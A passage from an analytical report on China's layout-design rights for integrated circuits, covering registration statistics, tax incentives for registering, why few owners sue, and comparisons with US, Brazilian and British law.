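| 2025 | 11,482 | 22 | 10,302 | 3 | 1 |

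Annual applications rose tenfold, from 2,058 in 2015 to 20,353 in 2021, then fell 44 per cent by 2025. Certificates fell 6 per cent in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with ip fray's report that announced registrations rose 11.8 per cent that year. The decline also weakens the idea that companies are registering more layouts because they have more designs to protect.

Many applications from the peak years never led to a certificate. CNIPA received 49,131 applications in 2020–2022 but issued only 33,920 certificates, and it has not made up the difference since. Applicants may have abandoned some of these, and CNIPA may have rejected others.

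From 2019 to 2025 CNIPA issued 72,760 certificates, or about 3,600 for every civil appeal that reached the tribunal. The rate of litigation is higher than this suggests because many lawsuits end without an appeal. China IPR's *Reading the SPC IP Court's 2025 Annual Report* (2026) points out that the tribunal's figures do not show how many technology cases the lower courts hear. Even if owners filed ten lawsuits for every appeal, they would have filed only 200 in seven years. Over the same period the tribunal received 842 civil appeals about plant variety rights, which are also specialised.

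### Why companies register

A registration can help a Chinese company gain official "high-tech enterprise" status, which cuts its corporate income tax rate from the usual 25 per cent to 15 per cent. On a taxable profit of 10 million yuan, that saves 1 million yuan a year.

To get this status, a company must own intellectual property and score more than 70 out of 100 for its capacity to innovate, among other conditions. The scoring guidelines from the Ministry of Science and Technology and two other agencies (2016) divide intellectual property into two classes. Class I includes layout rights and invention patents, while Class II includes utility models (a simpler kind of patent), design patents and software copyrights.

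The number of rights counts for up to 8 points. One Class I right earns 7 or 8 points, while five Class II rights earn only 5 or 6. A company may use a Class II right for only one application, but the guidelines set no such limit for Class I rights, so one layout could apparently support several renewals.

This makes a layout an attractive way to reach the top score, because CNIPA does not examine it as thoroughly as an invention. But experts also award up to 8 points for how advanced the technology is and up to 8 for how much it supports the company's main products. The company must also meet separate requirements on research spending and staff.

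The guidelines date from 2016, but Shanghai's science and technology commission (2026) still cites them as the basis for this year's applications. Several other schemes also reward registrations:

- **Tax relief for leading chip designers.** A company needs at least eight invention patents, layout registrations and software copyrights in total, under a notice from the National Development and Reform Commission and four other bodies (2026). Eight layouts would be enough to meet this condition.
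- **"Little giant" status.** This is an official label for specialised smaller companies. Since April 2026 it has required at least four Class I rights, as the news site Huanqiu reports.
- **Local programmes.** A Shenzhen city government document includes layouts in Class I but excludes any right that changed hands less than a year earlier. The exclusion suggests that officials were worried about companies buying rights just to qualify.

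These incentives probably explain part of the boom. Domestic applications rose from 1,970 in 2015 to 20,274 in 2021, while foreign applications fell from 88 to 79. Foreign companies that sell chips in China also risk being copied, but their registrations don't help their Chinese subsidiaries obtain high-tech status. A subsidiary must own the right itself. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese chip design was also growing fast, and a foreign group that registers through a Chinese subsidiary probably counts as domestic.

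The incentives do not explain the fall after 2021, because the 2016 guidelines stayed in force. One possible reason is that CNIPA told local governments in January 2021 to phase out subsidies for patents. The instruction did not cover layouts, but some local governments may have cut subsidies for both.

Research on patents gives another reason for caution. Zhang Hanyu and Wu Zhenlei (2022) studied listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2020. To qualify for high-tech status, companies had to spend at least 3 per cent of revenue on research, and a comparison of those just above and just below this threshold found that some had adjusted their reported spending to qualify. Across the whole sample, companies with the status produced more and better patents. Near the threshold, however, those that appeared to manipulate their spending applied for fewer patents. The study shows that companies respond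 to the tax rules, but not that they file worthless applications.

A company may also register an original layout mainly for tax reasons. China has several thousand chip-design companies, so 11,482 applications is only a few per company, which genuine design work could easily produce. Companies also register layouts to prove when a design existed, as the defendant did in the 2009 Shenzhen case, or to offer the right to a lender as collateral. The number of applications is therefore weak evidence of how much companies fear copying.

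### Why so few owners sue

Copying may be rare, which is plausible for advanced processors because they are so difficult to copy exactly. But nobody has to report copying, and a design's owner usually has to open a rival's chip to detect it. The chips in the leading Chinese cases measure electricity, drive LED digits or capture images. They are much easier to copy than an AI processor, and a copier can sell millions of them without attracting much attention.

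Settlement is a weaker explanation. Of all the civil appeals that the tribunal concluded in 2025, not just those about layouts, the parties withdrew 25.0 per cent and settled another 12.4 per cent through mediation, according to China IP Law Update. But the tribunal counts cases when they arrive, so settlements during an appeal do not reduce the numbers in the table. Settlement could explain the low number of layout appeals only if layout disputes settled much more often before appeal than patent disputes, which led to 7,860 infringement appeals to the tribunal in the same seven years. That could happen if layout owners mostly sued small companies that gave in quickly, but there is no evidence that they do.

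Difficulty of proof must deter some owners. HiTrend got its final judgment more than four and a half years after buying the chips it used as evidence, which is nearly half the maximum life of a layout right. But proof is also difficult in trade secret cases, and the tribunal still received 355 appeals about them. Many more companies could bring trade secret claims, because trade secrets exist in every industry, but the comparison suggests that owners will bring a difficult case when they have enough to gain.

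Owners of layouts often have little to gain from suing. HiTrend won only about 0.32 yuan for each chip its rival said it had sold. At that rate, damages from a smaller seller would barely cover the cost of an expert comparison of the layouts.

Foreign companies seem to have made this calculation before registering. They do not avoid Chinese intellectual property law in general, since foreign parties took part in 16.2 per cent of the tribunal's new cases in 2025. China IPR notes that they appear more often in disputes over whether a patent is valid than in infringement suits, and takes this as a sign that they care more about securing rights than enforcing them. Yet they seldom seek to secure rights in layouts, and filed only 0.2 per cent of applications in 2025.

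### The United States after 1984

The American record is longer and helps test the explanation that awards are too small. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American chip makers complained that competitors, especially in Japan, were photographing their chips and selling copies at low prices. Chips then had few layers and large features, so they were fairly easy to copy. The Copyright Office had refused to register chips because it considered them useful articles.

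Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Like the Chinese Regulations, it protects registered layouts for ten years and permits reverse engineering. An owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits, or ask the court for an award of up to $250,000 without proving either.

Only a handful of lawsuits under the Act led to published judgments in its first twenty years. The owner won in both of the best-known appeals.

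*Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992) concerned chips that convert digital image data into colours on a computer screen. Brooktree's design repeated a ten-transistor memory cell more than 6,000 times over about 80 per cent of the chip. AMD's engineers first tried other arrangements, then changed to the same ten-transistor cell after examining Brooktree's chip again.

AMD argued that it had spent two and a half years and more than $3 million on its own design, and produced a large file of engineering documents as evidence. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, upheld the jury's verdict for Brooktree. It held that copying a substantial part of the layout was infringement, even if AMD had designed the rest. The documents could support a defence of reverse engineering, but the jury could still reject that defence when the resulting cell was so similar to Brooktree's.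 Brooktree won about $25 million in total for infringement of its layouts and patents.

In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), Altera accused Clear Logic of copying the arrangement of transistor groups in Altera's programmable chips. Customers used Altera's software to configure these chips for their own products. Clear Logic took the configuration files from those customers and used them to make cheaper chips that did the same job but could not be reprogrammed.

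Clear Logic replied that this arrangement was only an idea, which the Act does not protect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because the groups had physical positions on the chip that affected how it worked. It upheld the jury's verdict, which was worth more than $30 million to Altera. The decision makes it harder to avoid liability by changing individual transistors while keeping the general floor plan.

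American owners could therefore win large sums, and could ask for a fixed award when they lacked evidence of loss, yet few sued. Large awards alone do not seem to make owners use a layout law regularly. They may still make a difference in China, where more companies make the older, cheaper chips that are easiest to copy.

### Brazil and Britain

Brazil has even fewer registrations. Wolters Kluwer reports that its patent office received seven applications and granted five registrations in 2025. China received about 1,600 times as many applications. Wolters Kluwer acknowledges that the two countries' chip industries are too different for a direct comparison, but concludes that registration is established practice in China and marginal in Brazil.

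A 2007 Brazilian statute created both the country's layout right and a tax incentive programme for chip companies. Companies in the programme were supposed to seek protection in Brazil for the results of approved research projects. This produced so few registrations that incentives probably have little effect without a large industry. Brazil also has criminal penalties for some kinds of layout infringement, but according to Wolters Kluwer it has no developed enforcement practice, so the penalties probably do little to deter copying.

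Registrations are a poor measure of how widely a country protects layouts. Britain, for example, protects qualifying layouts automatically, so there are no registrations to count. If China adopted the British system, its 11,482 annual applications would disappear from the statistics, even though designers would lose no protection against copying.

### Is the right obsolete?

Critics argue that legislators designed layout laws for a kind of copying that has largely disappeared. By the time a copier has recovered all the layers of a modern chip and adapted them to another foundry's process, the original may already have a successor.

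Automation also weakens the right, because the layout it protects is now the easiest part of the design to replace. When engineers drew layouts by hand, a company that copied a circuit also saved months of drawing by copying its layout. Now software can draw a new layout from the netlist, and that layout may not infringe.

Much of a chip's value also now lies outside its layout. Customers may choose a processor for its software, and chip companies license many reusable blocks as code rather than as finished layouts. Copyright, contracts, patents and trade secrets protect both better than layout rights do.

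These arguments are strong for large digital chips but much weaker for analogue and power chips, which engineers still lay out largely by hand. Manufacturers may keep making the same power chip on an older process for many years, which gives a copier time to recover its costs. The Chinese cases mostly involve chips of this general type.

Some reusable blocks also fit the old law well. The designer of a "hard" block supplies it as a finished layout for a particular foundry, so anyone who copies the block from a chip or a leaked file copies the layout itself.

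Photonic chips may give the right a new use. The width, bends and spacing of a waveguide largely determine what it does to the light, so the shape makes up more of the invention than it does in a digital circuit. Wolters Kluwer reports that Brazil's patent office registered a photonic circuit with a hexagonal structure for a university in Campina Grande in November 2025, although Brazilian law still refers only to an "electronic function". It is too early to know whether companies will copy these chips, or whether patents will protect them better.

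The right therefore looks obsolete for the chips that attract the most political attention, but still useful for less prominent ones. The small number of lawsuits is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the published court figures do not separate analogue chips from digital ones.

### Does the right deter copying or encourage innovation?

Lawsuits would be rare either if the right deterred every copier or if owners considered it useless. To tell which is true, we would need to know how many companies decided against copying a layout because it was registered.

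A simple calculation gives some idea of what deterrence requires. Suppose a copier gains an amount *G*. The owner catches it and wins in court with probability *p*, and the court then orders it to pay *m* times that gain. On average, copying is unprofitable only if:

*p* × *m* × *G* > *G*, or *p* > 1/*m*

With ordinary damages, *m* is 1, so copying pays unless the owner is certain to win. For copying to lose money, the owner must win more than one time in three if *m* is 3, and more than one time in five if *m* is at its maximum of 5. The calculation leaves out legal costs and the loss of masks and stock, which can be serious for a small company. But with so few cases in the tribunal, a typical copier is unlikely to face a 20 per cent chance of losing in court, unless copying is very rare.

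Some indirect evidence suggests that registrations do not worry competitors much. In seven years, the tribunal received only four administrative appeals about layouts and more than 4,500 about patent invalidation. If registrations were keeping competitors out of valuable markets, more competitors would presumably have tried to have the registrations revoked. However, the old rules discouraged such attempts because outsiders could only suggest a revocation.

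No published study appears to have isolated the effect of layout protection on copying or innovation. That effect would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes made around the same time. In the United States, Congress created the Federal Circuit, which strengthened patents, two years before the 1984 Act, and a chip trade agreement with Japan followed two years after the Act. Many other countries introduced layout rights because of TRIPS, along with changes to the rest of their intellectual property law.

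The closest well-known study is about patents. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), by the economists Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis, analysed 95 American chip companies from 1979 to 1995 and drew on interviews with people in the industry. The number of patents per dollar of research roughly doubled during the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies wanted large portfolios to negotiate with competitors and to avoid being shut out of technology they needed. A layout registration gives a company little leverage in such negotiations, because a competitor that draws its own layout does not need a licence.

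Wolters Kluwer offers the memory maker CXMT as an example of how money, research and intellectual property reinforce one another. CXMT's revenue rose from 9.09 billion yuan in 2023 to 61.80 billion in 2025, and it spent 9.59 billion on research in 2025. This happened under the 2001 Regulations, so a Chinese chip company could grow very quickly without the revised layout rules, but these figures don't show whether the old rules helped.

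### Which causes of low use did the revision address?

The State Council mainly addressed the cost of proof and the size of awards. An owner with a clear declaration of originality should spend less time explaining what it wants to protect, and a court can now multiply damages for wilful and serious copying. But the owner still has to discover the copy and pay for a comparison of the two chips. A multiplier also helps little if the copied block was worth only a few hundred thousand yuan, or if the owner cannot establish a base amount of damages for the court to multiply.

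Advanced chips are hard to copy, and competitors can legally design a new layout for the same circuit. The revision changes neither fact. If either is the main reason there are so few lawsuits, the changes to damages and procedure will have little effect on the number. The law deliberately allows new layouts for the same circuit, because otherwise a layout right would work like a patent granted without examination.

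The Regulations largely do not cover tax incentives. Article 20 forbids applications not based on genuine creative work, which should exclude made-up or copied layouts. It does not stop a company from registering an original layout only to earn points, and the agencies that score companies have kept layouts in Class I. Letting anyone request revocation may not change much either, because a competitor has little reason to pay to challenge a registration that lowers another company's tax bill but does not threaten its own sales.
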